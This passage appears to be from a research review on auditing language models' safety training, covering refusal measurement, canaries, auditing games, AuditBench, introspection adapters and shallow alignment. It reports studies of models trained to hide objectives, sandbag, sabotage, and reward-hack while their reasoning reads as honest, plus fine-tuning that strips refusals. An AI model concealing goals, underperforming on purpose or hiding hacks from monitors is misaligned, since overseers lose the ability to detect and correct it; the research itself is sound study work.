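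The main result held for the other three models of similar size. Training on rationales alone instead of refusal statements with rationales raised compliance with XSTest's harmless requests from 49% to 75% for Mistral, from 44% to 68% for Gemma and from 37% to 65% for Qwen. The result also held when Kim and Kim cut each rationale to one sentence, about as long as a refusal statement, so the length of the answers doesn't explain it. On four test sets that include attempts to get around safety training, the Llama model complied with about as many harmful requests after training on rationales alone (20%) as after training on both parts (21%).

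Kim and Kim also tried to identify the words each model relied on by blanking out one token of a request at a time and measuring how much this changed the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer. They then inspected 79 XSTest requests by hand. The influential words were meaningful parts of the request in 78 cases for the model trained on rationales alone, but in only seven for the model trained with refusal statements. In 48 cases, the second model's influential words were isolated risky words.

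The compliance rates are better evidence of reliance on overt harm cues than the first-token results, because they compare the same behavior in both models. The rationale-trained model answered a question about balloons with "Blowing up a balloon can be", so its first token depended on the subject. The other model's first token often determined whether it would refuse.

### Counting refusals by keyword

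Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching the answers for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", and Lu and colleagues used a similar filter. Keyword scoring is easy to run and repeat, but it detects only certain wordings. Safety training changes both how often a model refuses and how it words its refusals, so a change in the keyword count could come from either.

Searching for stock phrases could badly miscount refusals by Kim and Kim's models. When asked how to blow up a house, the model trained on rationales alone began its answer with "It is highly illegal and dangerous" and gave no help. Such a search would probably count that answer as compliance. Kim and Kim avoided this problem by having another language model judge the answers.

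Keyword matching identifies conventional refusals fairly well. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two automatic methods with human labels on answers to XSTest. Keyword matching agreed with the human consensus on 90.0% of the answers, and WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognize refusals, agreed on 96.3%. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.80 for keyword matching and 0.93 for WildGuard.

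However, the errors can depend on the model's stage of training. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) defends keyword matching for measuring over-refusal, partly because earlier researchers had found it came close to human judgment. But keyword matching flagged only 0.4% of a base model's answers as refusals, while a safety classifier flagged 3.2%. Base models don't reliably use stock phrases, so keywords miss some of their refusals. After fine-tuning, keyword matching usually flagged more answers than the classifier did.

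Comparing refusal rates before and after safety training can therefore exaggerate the increase. An error of a few percentage points would matter little for the filing-cabinet requests, where refusal rose from 3.6% to 71.4%, but it could account for a small effect, such as a three-point change after one edit.

Some newer models also avoid answering without refusing outright. *Refusal Steering* (2025) gives examples of Chinese models that respond to politically sensitive questions by changing the subject or leaving out information. An auditor who counts only phrases like "I cannot" would miss these responses.

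Switching to a classifier doesn't fully solve the problem. When Kim and Kim compared WildGuard with human labels on answers from their rationale-trained model, kappa was only 0.60. Their human labelers used a stricter standard and counted vague, evasive answers as refusals, which probably explains part of the disagreement. The unusual wording of the model's refusals may explain some of the rest. Kim and Kim's own judge, instructed to apply the stricter standard, reached 0.81. A method that works on one model's refusals may fail on another's, so an auditor should have people label a sample of answers from each model in a comparison.

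## Checking an audit on models whose training is known

To measure how often a method is right about a model's training, an auditor needs to test it on models whose training is already known. People can check a program that counts refusals by labeling some answers themselves, but those labels wouldn't show what the developer trained the model on.

False positives are the hardest part to measure. To find out how often a test would wrongly accuse a developer, an auditor would have to train the same model many times without the suspected data and count how often the test still flagged it. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) points out that outsiders can't do this for a commercial model, because they don't know the rest of its training data and couldn't afford the training runs. An outside auditor usually has one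 deployed model and can't train others, which also rules out the strongest membership tests, according to *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026).

Zhang and colleagues conclude that membership inference on ordinary text can't prove that a developer trained on it. They hold this even for a test that did well on models with known training data, because its error rate may not carry over to another model. This is a good argument against using a false-positive rate from one model to accuse the developer of another. Testing on models with known data is still worth doing, because it can expose a method that doesn't work at all.

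### Published data and planted strings

The simplest way to check an audit is to run it on a model whose training data is public, such as OLMo 2 or Tulu 3. Many of the experiments in earlier sections used these models. For OLMo 3, the public data includes preference pairs as well as supervised examples.

An auditor can look up whether a phrase is in such a dataset, but not whether the model uses the phrase because of it. A model may reproduce a sentence because the sentence appeared many times in its training data or because it is easy to predict. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) separated these causes by inserting text at random. They pretrained pairs of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters. One model in each pair was trained on an ordinary web corpus, and the other on the same corpus with extra passages, biographies and test questions. They randomly assigned each text to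 be inserted 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The texts with zero copies are a fair comparison group, and the model trained on the ordinary corpus is an almost perfectly matched reference model.

For some texts, Wei and colleagues wrote two versions with the same meaning and inserted one, chosen at random, into the training data. This design suits the study of lexical fingerprints because a preference for the inserted version shows memory of the wording and not just the meaning. Hubble covers only pretraining, but a safety version would be easy to design. For each harmful request, a researcher could write two equivalent refusals and train on one chosen at random.

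The owner of a dataset can also plant a marker string, usually called a canary. Suppose the owner adds a made-up case number to the PIN refusal, drawn at random from 10,000 possible numbers. An auditor later measures a model's loss on the refusal with each of the 10,000 numbers in turn and ranks the results. If the developer didn't use the dataset, the model has no connection to the draw, so the real number is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. Suppose the auditor accuses the developer only when the real number is among the $k$ lowest losses out of a set $\mathcal{X}$ of possible numbers. Zhang and colleagues show that then

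$$\text{false-positive rate}\le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

With $k=100$, the rate is at most 1%, and establishing this doesn't require training another model. The guarantee fails if people copy the canary into other texts the developer trains on, so the canary should be something nobody would want to quote.

Developers may filter out strings that look random. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes more natural canaries, which a language model writes to be unique but similar to the fine-tuning data. The paper covers developers who audit their own models and recommends planting the canaries in the training run that produces the final model. To keep the guarantee, the owner of a safety dataset would need to draw each canary at random from a set of equally natural alternatives and keep the rest private.

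Reinforcement learning needs a different kind of canary, because it doesn't train a model to reproduce fixed text. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, tested one that could show whether a developer is training on users' private documents. The auditor puts a rare marker in some documents and gives better feedback to answers about them that contain an odd pattern, such as a short string of emojis. If the developer trains on the documents together with the feedback, the marker should make the pattern more likely. The test averages this change over many documents $d$ and questions $q$:

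$$s=\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(m\mid d_{\text{marked}},q)-\log p(m\mid d,q)\right]$$

where $m$ is the pattern.

Chen and colleagues trained 100 models on a question-answering task, half with the documents and half without. About 1% of the training examples contained canaries. The test flagged 67% of the models trained with the documents (confidence interval 33% to 77%) at a threshold that also flagged 10% of those trained without them. This is too weak to support an accusation, because if one developer in ten broke the rule, fewer than half of those flagged would be guilty.

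### Auditing games

Model organisms provide another kind of ground truth because researchers deliberately planted their behaviors. In an auditing game, researchers test whether auditors who don't know the planted behavior can find it.

The best-known example is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues. They trained a model to exploit the biases of a reward model, which grades answers during training, and to keep this objective secret. Three of the four teams of human auditors discovered the secret objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

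In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic later gave the same challenge to AI agents that could chat with the model, inspect its activations and search its training data by meaning. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The search tool and the interpretability tools were both key to success. This fits Rosser and Lee's finding that reading the training data worked better than computing influence scores. But Anthropic developed and tested the agents on the same challenge, so the success rates may be too high. They also may not apply to human auditors, because the agents sometimes failed in ways that people wouldn't.

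A game also needs harmless models to measure false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues gave auditors five models, two of which hid their abilities on some tests. The other three were harmless, but some had distracting habits such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. The auditors flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two that hid their abilities. After they were allowed to train the models, they still classified only two of the five correctly. An audit of lexical fingerprints involves looking for odd wording, so this result is a reason for caution about treating such wording as a sign of something hidden.

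Auditors did better in an easier game in January 2026. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless versions. A researcher working with an automated agent classified all five correctly. The agent's own report and average scores revealed only one saboteur, because the evidence against the other two got lost in summaries of thousands of conversations. An auditor who looks only at averages could miss a rare refusal phrase in the same way.

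### AuditBench

AuditBench uses an AI agent as the auditor, so researchers can run the same test repeatedly, which human auditors can't do once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 hidden behaviors in four ways, producing 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. One behavior is giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and another is quietly favoring Russia's interests. Half of the models learned their behavior from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess.

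The agent investigates a model and makes ten guesses about its behavior. It succeeds if any of them is right.

| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuations of plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| User turns written by the audited model, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forced answer openings, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |

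The agent can have the audited model write the user's turn, a method researchers also use to extract training requests. This worked very well on the models that flatter Anthropic's researchers, because those models wrote requests from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. With this tool, the agent identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one such model and 14 of 16 on another. It rarely did so with chat alone, and tools that read the model's activations didn't help.

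Without the helper model, the agent had to write its own prompts for these three tools, and it did no better than with ordinary chat. An extraction method may therefore fail in an audit because the auditor tried too few prompts.

The results also depended heavily on how the models were trained. Text continuation led to the right answer in 86.6% of runs on one group of models trained on documents. On the hardest group, which was trained on conversations and more strongly trained not to confess, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor who tested a method only on the first group would badly overestimate how well it works.

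All 56 models in AuditBench have a planted behavior, so it doesn't measure false alarms on clean models. None of the 14 behaviors is a habit of using certain words in refusals, so a researcher would have to make new models to test an audit of refusal phrases.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting a behavior in a model can damage the rest of the model. They compared two models that showed the same planted behavior about 71% of the time, and one of them kept repeating itself in ordinary conversation. Across 19 model organisms, a common tool for reading activations worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. An auditing method may therefore do badly in a test because the model is damaged.

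Wang and colleagues suggest moving the trained weights partway back toward the original ones:

$$W=(1-q)\,W_{\text{original}}+q\,W_{\text{trained}}$$

A smaller $q$ preserves more of the original model but weakens the planted behavior. A researcher testing an audit of wording could therefore lower $q$ until a planted phrase is as rare as a real fingerprint would be, and then see whether the audit still finds it.

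### Introspection adapters

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained models to describe their own planted habits. They fine-tuned one base model into hundreds of versions, each with a known habit, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context. They then trained a single LoRA module, the introspection adapter, across all of these versions, so that each version with the adapter attached should describe its habit when asked a general question about its behavior. An auditor can attach the same adapter to a new fine-tuned version of the base model and ask the same questions.

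On AuditBench, an agent with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues give 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best method that reads activations. The adapter's lead may be smaller, because Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for text continuation with a helper model. The adapter gave a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on a replica of the model from Marks and colleagues' game. Over 100 questions, its answers disclosed 16 of its 52 behaviors with the adapter and two without it. The answers never mentioned the objective behind the behaviors, which was to score well with the reward model.

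In another experiment, nine models had learned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. Their reports led to the right behavior 57.8% of the time but never mentioned the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues explain that the names of the ciphers had appeared only in the users' messages, which the models weren't trained to write. For the same reason, an adapter used to audit wording might report that a model refuses too often without identifying which phrase in a request triggers the refusal.

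The main weakness is false alarms. A model with none of the habits that the adapter was trained on often reports one anyway, so an auditor should treat these reports as hypotheses to test.

Adapters also have more trouble with changes that nobody planted. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 fine-tuned models from a public website and measured how each had changed in 13 safety categories. They trained adapters to report whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither. On new models and new categories, a standard adapter was right 47.0% of the time for models based on Qwen3-14B and 43.6% for models based on Gemma3-12B. Always giving the most common answer from the training data would have scored 48.4% and 51.0%. The standard adapter beat that strategy on a measure that weights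 the three answers equally, so it had learned something, but not enough to rely on. An improved adapter was right 56.3% and 51.9% of the time.

### An invented audit

Suppose an auditor suspects that a developer trained a chat model on a public safety dataset in which many refusals contain the phrase "puts someone's savings at risk". Before questioning any model, the auditor lists 500 distinctive phrases from the dataset, including this one, and writes 2,000 different requests for help with fraud. The auditor randomly assigns 1,000 requests to the audited model and the other 1,000 to a reference model that wasn't trained on the dataset. Each model answers each of its requests once, and a script counts exact matches to the listed phrases.

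| | Answers with the phrase | Answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Audited model | 42 | 958 |
| Reference model | 6 | 994 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of seeing the phrase in the two models:

$$\frac{42/958}{6/994}\approx 7.3$$

This figure is imprecise because the reference model used the phrase only six times. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 17.

To test whether chance could explain the difference, the auditor divides it by its standard error. The phrase appears in 48 of the 2,000 answers overall, or 2.4%, so

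$$z=\frac{0.042-0.006}{\sqrt{0.024\times 0.976\times\left(\frac{1}{1000}+\frac{1}{1000}\right)}}\approx 5.3$$

For a single phrase, the usual two-sided threshold is 1.96, which a score exceeds by chance 5% of the time. With 500 phrases, about 25 would pass that threshold even if the models didn't differ. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of phrases. Each phrase is then tested at the 0.01% level, a threshold of about 3.9. This keeps the chance of any false alarm among the 500 phrases to 5% or less, whether or not the phrases overlap.

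The phrase easily passes the test. The auditor can be confident that the audited model uses it more often than the reference model does on requests like these, but the test doesn't show why.

### Other explanations for the phrase

At least five other explanations would produce the same numbers, and each needs its own control.

| Explanation | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
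| A shared teacher model | Audit another student of the same teacher that never saw the dataset | The other student uses the phrase about as often |
| Refusals copied from the web | Give the base model the openings of refusals and count the phrase in its continuations | The base model already favors the phrase |
| A hidden system prompt | Repeat the audit with no system prompt, or with one the auditor wrote | The phrase becomes rare |
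| A reward | Count the phrase before and after reinforcement learning, and grade matched refusals with and without it | The phrase spreads during this stage and raises the grade |
| A poorly matched reference model | Use several reference models and count the phrase per refusal | The difference shrinks or depends on the reference |

The reference model is the easiest part of the audit to get wrong. Suppose the audited model refused 900 of its 1,000 requests and the reference model only 300. The phrase then appears in 4.7% of the audited model's refusals and 2% of the reference model's, so $z$ is about 2.0, well below 3.9. Much of the original difference came from the audited model refusing more often.

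Treutlein and colleagues had a similar problem with their baseline. All three saboteurs would have stood out against the ordinary version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but so would the two harmless models, because they also misbehaved more than it did. Auditors of commercial models will rarely have a reference model as well matched as those in the Hubble pairs.

Copying from the web is hard to rule out because a published text can influence other texts. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked Harry Potter's name at random from a list that also contained "Leo Osborne". A model that had never trained on the novels would still assign the real name a higher probability, because many reviews and fan pages mention it. Similarly, a model can learn a refusal phrase from people who quoted the dataset. If the base model assigns the phrase a higher probability than its alternatives, the auditor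 can't tell whether the phrase came from the dataset or from texts that quote it.

An outsider can test for a hidden system prompt on any open model. Testing for a reward requires the developer's records, as in OpenAI's goblin case. An outsider can test for a shared teacher if they know which teacher to suspect and can find another of its student models.

Several of these explanations can be true at once, so the auditor shouldn't accept the dataset explanation just because one alternative fails. The strongest evidence from outside would come from a canary in the dataset, such as a random case number, because a teacher, a reward or a system prompt wouldn't be expected to make the model favor that number.

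The auditor should also run the whole procedure on models that certainly didn't use the dataset. If the audit flags none of 20 such models, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Getting that upper limit below 5% takes 59 such models with no false positives.

### Choosing phrases after reading the answers

The threshold of 3.9 is valid only because the auditor wrote the list before reading the answers. Suppose the auditor had instead read the answers first and tested only one phrase that seemed unusually common. The formula would give the threshold for a single test, 1.96, even though the auditor had in effect compared every phrase in the answers and picked the most extreme.

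Chance alone can produce impressive results this way. If the models do not really differ on any of 500 independent phrases, the largest $z$ in either direction will typically be about 3.2. In a single planned test, a value that extreme would occur by chance only about once in 700 tries.

One remedy is to correct for every phrase the auditor could have picked. If the answers contain 20,000 different phrases, the threshold for $z$ rises to about 4.7, and the invented result still passes. The auditor can also look for phrases in half of the answers and test them on the other half. If the phrase appeared 21 times in the audited model's remaining 500 answers and three times in the reference model's, $z$ would be about 3.7, far above the 1.96 needed for one phrase chosen in advance.

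The same problem affects the choice of method. After their auditing game ended, Taylor and colleagues tried more techniques on models whose secrets they now knew. Some techniques looked promising, but the researchers warn that this is not strong evidence that the auditors could have won with them. An auditor who tries several prompts, reference models and definitions of a match should choose one version using models whose training is known, then run it once on the audited model.

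### When an audit finds nothing

A negative result is weak evidence because an audit can easily miss a real fingerprint. If the phrase had appeared in 15 of the audited model's answers instead of 42, it would still have been two and a half times as common as in the reference model, but $z$ would have been only about 2.0. The auditor would then need roughly 4,000 answers from each model to have an even chance of passing the threshold of 3.9. A phrase that never appears in 1,000 answers could have a true rate of up to 0.3%.

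Collecting more answers won't help if the requests don't elicit the behavior. The agent tested one AuditBench model that expresses skepticism of AI regulation. It found this behavior in one of 16 runs using ordinary chat and in 15 of 16 using text continuation with a helper model. An auditor who had used only chat would probably have cleared that model. Likewise, the phrase about savings might appear only in answers about elderly victims or answers in another language.

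The dataset may also have left no trace of its wording. A developer could paraphrase the refusals before training on them, or train the model on other data afterwards. Wei and colleagues found that models can forget planted text if they stop seeing it during pretraining, and they may also forget a refusal phrase when later training favors different wording.

An auditor can make a negative result more informative by planting a similar phrase in comparable models at several known rates and running the same audit on them. If the audit reliably finds the phrase when it appears in 2% of answers but not when it appears in 1%, the auditor can report that the audited model probably doesn't use any of the 500 phrases in more than about 2% of its answers to such requests. The result still wouldn't show whether the developer used the dataset.

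## What recovered wording shows about shallow and deep alignment

Suppose an auditor shows that a model learned the phrase "puts someone's savings at risk" from a particular safety dataset. The model might refuse to help with fraud because it recognizes the harm, or because the request resembles those in the dataset. In the second case, many people would call its alignment shallow.

Researchers use "shallow" in at least four senses. It can mean that safety training mainly changed the first few words of the model's answers, that refusal depends on cues in the request, that refusal depends on the chat template, or that later fine-tuning easily removes refusal. A model can be shallow in one sense but not another.

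### The first few tokens

Qi and colleagues use the word in the first sense. By their definition, a deeply aligned model can still recover after its answer has started to go wrong.

To measure depth, they took harmful answers to 330 harmful instructions and compared an aligned model with its base model at every token. For a request $x$ and a harmful answer $y$, the difference at position $k$ is the KL divergence

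$$D_k=\sum_{v}\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ the models could write next. It is zero when the two models agree completely.

In an invented example, the aligned model begins its answer to the PIN request with "I" 90% of the time and the base model 20% of the time. With all other tokens grouped together, $D_1$ is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. Thirty tokens into a harmful answer, the aligned model gives the next harmful word a probability of 50% and the base model gives it 55%. The divergence there is about 0.005, so safety training has almost no effect on what the model writes at that point.

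The real Llama and Gemma models had the same pattern, with much higher divergence in the first few tokens than later. The aligned models continued a harmful answer more often when it already contained more harmful text, with the rate rising from near zero to over 50%.

Qi and colleagues think ordinary training naturally produces shallow alignment. People who write example answers don't start by helping with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning, so it is almost never penalized for continuing one.

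Any model that refuses has to differ from its base model from the first words, so high divergence there is not in itself a bad sign. The low divergence later is worrying, but it concerns only how the model carries out its decision. A model could judge a request by its full meaning and still express that judgment in three tokens. Llama-2-7B-Chat's habit of opening with "I cannot" or "I apologize" is therefore consistent with this kind of shallowness, but it does not show how the model chooses which requests to refuse.

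The problem remained in January 2026. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a study by Huawei researchers, tested 32 models with 3 to 235 billion parameters, plus eight commercial ones that included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It warns that services still take a safety risk when they let users write the start of an answer. Those three commercial models now have successors, so the result is a little dated.

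The three safest of the 32 models all reason before answering, and the study attributes their safety to reasoning and self-reflection. That may be right, but two of the three are OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, which presumably had similar safety training. Comparing different companies' models can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of the rest of their training.

### Cues and the chat template

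Dependence on cues in the request is a separate problem. A model could keep refusing from the first token of its answer to the last, and word its refusals in many different ways, but only refuse requests that contain "steal". The matched edits described earlier are the best evidence for this kind of shallow alignment, although the models still refused most requests after one alarming word was replaced.

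In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) call the template markers between the request and the answer the "template region". They suspect that models rely on it too heavily when deciding whether to refuse.

Their first experiment concerned attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. A model has many attention heads, each with its own weights on those tokens. For each head, the researchers added up the weight on a region $R$, averaged it over many requests, and calculated

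$$\delta_R=\alpha_R^{\text{harmful}}-\alpha_R^{\text{harmless}}$$

A positive value means the head draws more on that region when the request is harmful. In Gemma, Llama and Mistral models, many heads shifted from the request to the template.

Attention weights don't prove that the model uses the information, so the researchers also ran a causal test. They replaced some of the model's activations on a harmful request with its activations on a harmless one, and measured how much this changed the probability of complying. Replacing activations in the template region changed the probability more than replacing those in the request.

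This is good evidence about where the decision takes place, but it doesn't show that the decision is crude. A model processes text from left to right, so its activations in the template region can hold a summary of the whole request. Replacing those activations replaces the summary, however sophisticated it is. Also, the harmless requests matched the harmful ones only in length, so the swap changed the subject of the request as well as its harmfulness.

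*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports a more hopeful result. When the markers that introduce the assistant were inserted into the middle of an answer, the activations at those markers separated harmful from harmless text far better than the activations at the last word the model had written. The separation also became clearer as a harmful answer went on. So a model can be shallowly aligned in Qi and colleagues' sense, and go on writing a harmful answer, while its activations increasingly reflect the harm.

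Recovering a chat template from a model's output provides very little evidence about how deep the model's alignment is, because every chat model learns its template. The depth depends on what the model computes at the template's tokens.

### Loss under later fine-tuning

The fourth sense concerns how long safety training lasts. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with models that refused nearly all harmful requests and fine-tuned them on 100 ordinary, harmless examples. In the worst case, the model then complied with 85.7% of harmful requests. Accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%, so a company that fine-tunes a model on harmless data could remove most of the model's refusals and see little change in its usual tests.

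Randomly chosen examples and those that conflicted least with the safety training did about as much damage to it as those that conflicted most. This is evidence against the popular explanation that the damage comes from a few unusual examples that conflict with the training.

Guo and colleagues then looked for what was left of the refusals. They converted the activations after each layer $\ell$ into a score $z_\ell(t)$ for every possible first token $t$, and calculated a margin:

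$$m_\ell=\max_{t\in\mathcal{R}}z_\ell(t)-\max_{t\in\mathcal{C}}z_\ell(t)$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is a list of tokens that begin refusals and $\mathcal{C}$ is a list of tokens that begin helpful answers. Before the extra fine-tuning, the margin was positive near the output. Afterwards, the refusal scores still rose through the layers, but the compliance scores rose earlier and higher. The researchers conclude that the model still represents harm and that fine-tuning broke the link between this representation and refusal.

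They also found that a few safety examples restored refusal, and that a fixed refusal opening halved compliance without retraining. The first result supports their conclusion quite well, but the second is weaker evidence than it looks because Qi and colleagues got an even larger drop in compliance from a base model with no safety training.

The margin has a similar weakness, since it tracks stock opening words rather than harm itself. If a developer's refusal phrases survive the loss of the behavior, an auditor could recover them from a model that no longer refuses, so recovered safety wording doesn't prove that a model is safe.

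The chat template used in training affects how much refusal a model loses. For *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (September 2026), Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues trained small chat models on harmless instructions and on a larger model's predictions. They either kept the chat markers in the training text or removed them, but always tested with the markers. The table shows each model's compliance with harmful requests on the test where it deteriorated most.

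| Model and test | Before | Trained without markers | Trained with markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

A simple explanation is that training carries over best to the format in which it took place. Consistent with this, the models trained with markers also improved more at following instructions. If the explanation is right, both refusal and whatever behavior replaces it are partly tied to the chat format.

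Budathoki and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to the smaller model's template, but in their results, whether the two models' templates matched seems to have mattered more than which one the smaller model used. For Llama on HarmBench, compliance was 39.8% when both models used the markers and 29.8% when neither did. It was 13.4% when only the smaller model used them and 11.4% when only the larger one did, both close to the original 12.2%.

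Earlier work ranked templates differently. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat lost some safety with every template after fine-tuning on math problems, and that chat templates were generally safer than plain text. The two studies used different training methods, so we shouldn't conclude that either format is always safer.

How well the damage can be repaired also depends on the template. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) found that the success of existing repair methods varied sharply with the template used for the repair. The paper's own method did better, leaving compliance at 2.1% to 2.4% for Llama-2 and 6.6% to 11.1% for Qwen2.5, whichever template the earlier harmful training had used. But its results also got worse when the repaired model ran with a different template.

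### From recovered wording to what the model learned

A model can memorize a phrase and learn the concept from the same examples, so an auditor who recovers the wording of a model's safety training hasn't shown that the model learned only the wording.

Recovered wording is weak evidence that a model's alignment is shallow. Shallow and deep models both have to learn to write "I cannot help with that" if their training answers all begin that way, though they differ in what makes them write it. Suppose 90% of shallow models and 75% of deep ones would reproduce a given phrase. Recovering the phrase then raises the odds that a model is shallow by a factor of 1.2.

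Failure to recover the wording also doesn't show that the model learned something deeper, and assuming it does is probably the more dangerous mistake. Cues are mostly in users' requests, which developers often mask during training, so a model can react to a phrase that it would almost never write.

| | Behavior depends on the wording | Behavior does not depend on the wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Wording recovered** | Kim and Kim's models wrote the refusal statements from their training answers, and models trained without those statements answered far more harmless requests | Invented: a model recites the PIN refusal word for word, but also refuses the same scheme in any other words |
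| **Wording not recovered** | Shenoy and colleagues trained models to behave differently when a request was in a cipher, and the models' reports about themselves never mentioned the cipher | Invented: a developer trained on the PIN example, no prompt brings out its wording, and retraining without it changes nothing |

An auditor can use extraction to find only a model's row, and only when the extraction succeeds. If it fails, the model may still belong in the top row, because a different prompt might have worked. To find the column, the auditor has to change the wording and see what happens to the behavior.

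Even the top left cell isn't always bad news, since Kim and Kim's models still refused harmful requests.

### Evidence that would support a claim of shallowness

Three findings together would make a strong case that a model's refusals depend on wording: they vary with the cue when the meaning stays the same, they don't vary with the meaning when the cue is absent, and they change when the developer retrains the model on reworded data.

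An auditor can test the first two with four versions of each request. Here are invented results for two models.

| Request | Model A refuses | Model B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with the cue | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful, without the cue | 40% | 95% |
| Harmless, with the cue | 60% | 6% |
| Harmless, without the cue | 2% | 2% |

Adding the cue raises model A's refusal rate by 58 percentage points, whether or not the request is harmful. Making the request harmful raises it by 38 points. For model B, the cue adds 3.5 points on average, and making the request harmful adds 92.5.

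The two models have the same entries in the first and last rows. They would therefore score the same on a test set where every harmful request contains the cue and no harmless request does. AdvBench is close to such a test set because many of its requests sound openly criminal.

As with any matched edit, people have to check that the meaning stayed the same in the middle rows, because any change in meaning would be counted as part of the cue effect.

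These results would still not show that safety training caused model A's dependence on the cue. To test that, a developer could train two copies of the model on the same requests and refusals, using different wording for each copy. If each copy reacts to the cue from its own training data, the wording caused the reaction. If both react to the original cue, the dependence probably came from pretraining.

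Kim and Kim's experiment with the word "shoot" came closest to this, and found only a small effect.

Real results are likely to fall somewhere between models A and B. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) studied how models come to apply good advice in situations where it is bad. In one experiment, they trained four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on questions where keeping or sharing data is right, such as preserving research data so others can reproduce a result. They tested the models on situations where privacy matters, such as handling a mobile app's user data. A judge model rated 0.2% to 2.4% of the answers as misaligned before training and 11.9% to 31.2% afterwards.

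The researchers had deliberately worded the test questions like the training questions, so they checked how much of the effect this similarity explained. They had another model paraphrase the test questions to be as different as possible from the originals. They also identified the 20 input words that did most to bring out the learned answers, and made one set of paraphrases without those words and another that kept them.

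Paraphrasing lowered the rate of misaligned answers, and leaving out the 20 words lowered it about as much or slightly more. Paraphrases that kept the words generally brought the rate back toward the original level. In every case, the models still gave misaligned answers at well above their starting rate. Wording made the mistake more likely, but much of it came from a deeper similarity between the two kinds of question. The size of each effect is more informative than the label "shallow" or "deep", since neither describes the result well.

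This experiment also suggests a limit of training data audits in general. Each training example was fine in its own context, and the researchers removed the few that their judge model flagged as misaligned. An auditor who recovered the entire training set word for word could still have failed to predict the bad privacy advice.

### When the words change and the behavior does not

Training can also change a model's wording without changing the underlying behavior, or even while the behavior gets worse. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check it for reward hacking, which means getting a high grade through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes an example in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its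 reasoning as well.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyzes a small training run that was not part of Gemini 4 Argon or any other production model. Over the course of training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

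Someone who counted hacking words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, although hacking had increased by 26%. As a rough calculation, suppose the model hacked 100 times at the start and 126 times at the end. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the hacks it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80.

In a comparable run after Google removed the pressure on the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra hacking, since models can learn to hack during reinforcement learning without that penalty.

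Less direct pressure can have a similar effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, trained open models on programming tasks they could cheat on. With a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting from a reference copy, the models learned to cheat while their written reasoning described solving the problem honestly. One plausible reason is that honest-sounding reasoning is closer to what the reference copy would write.

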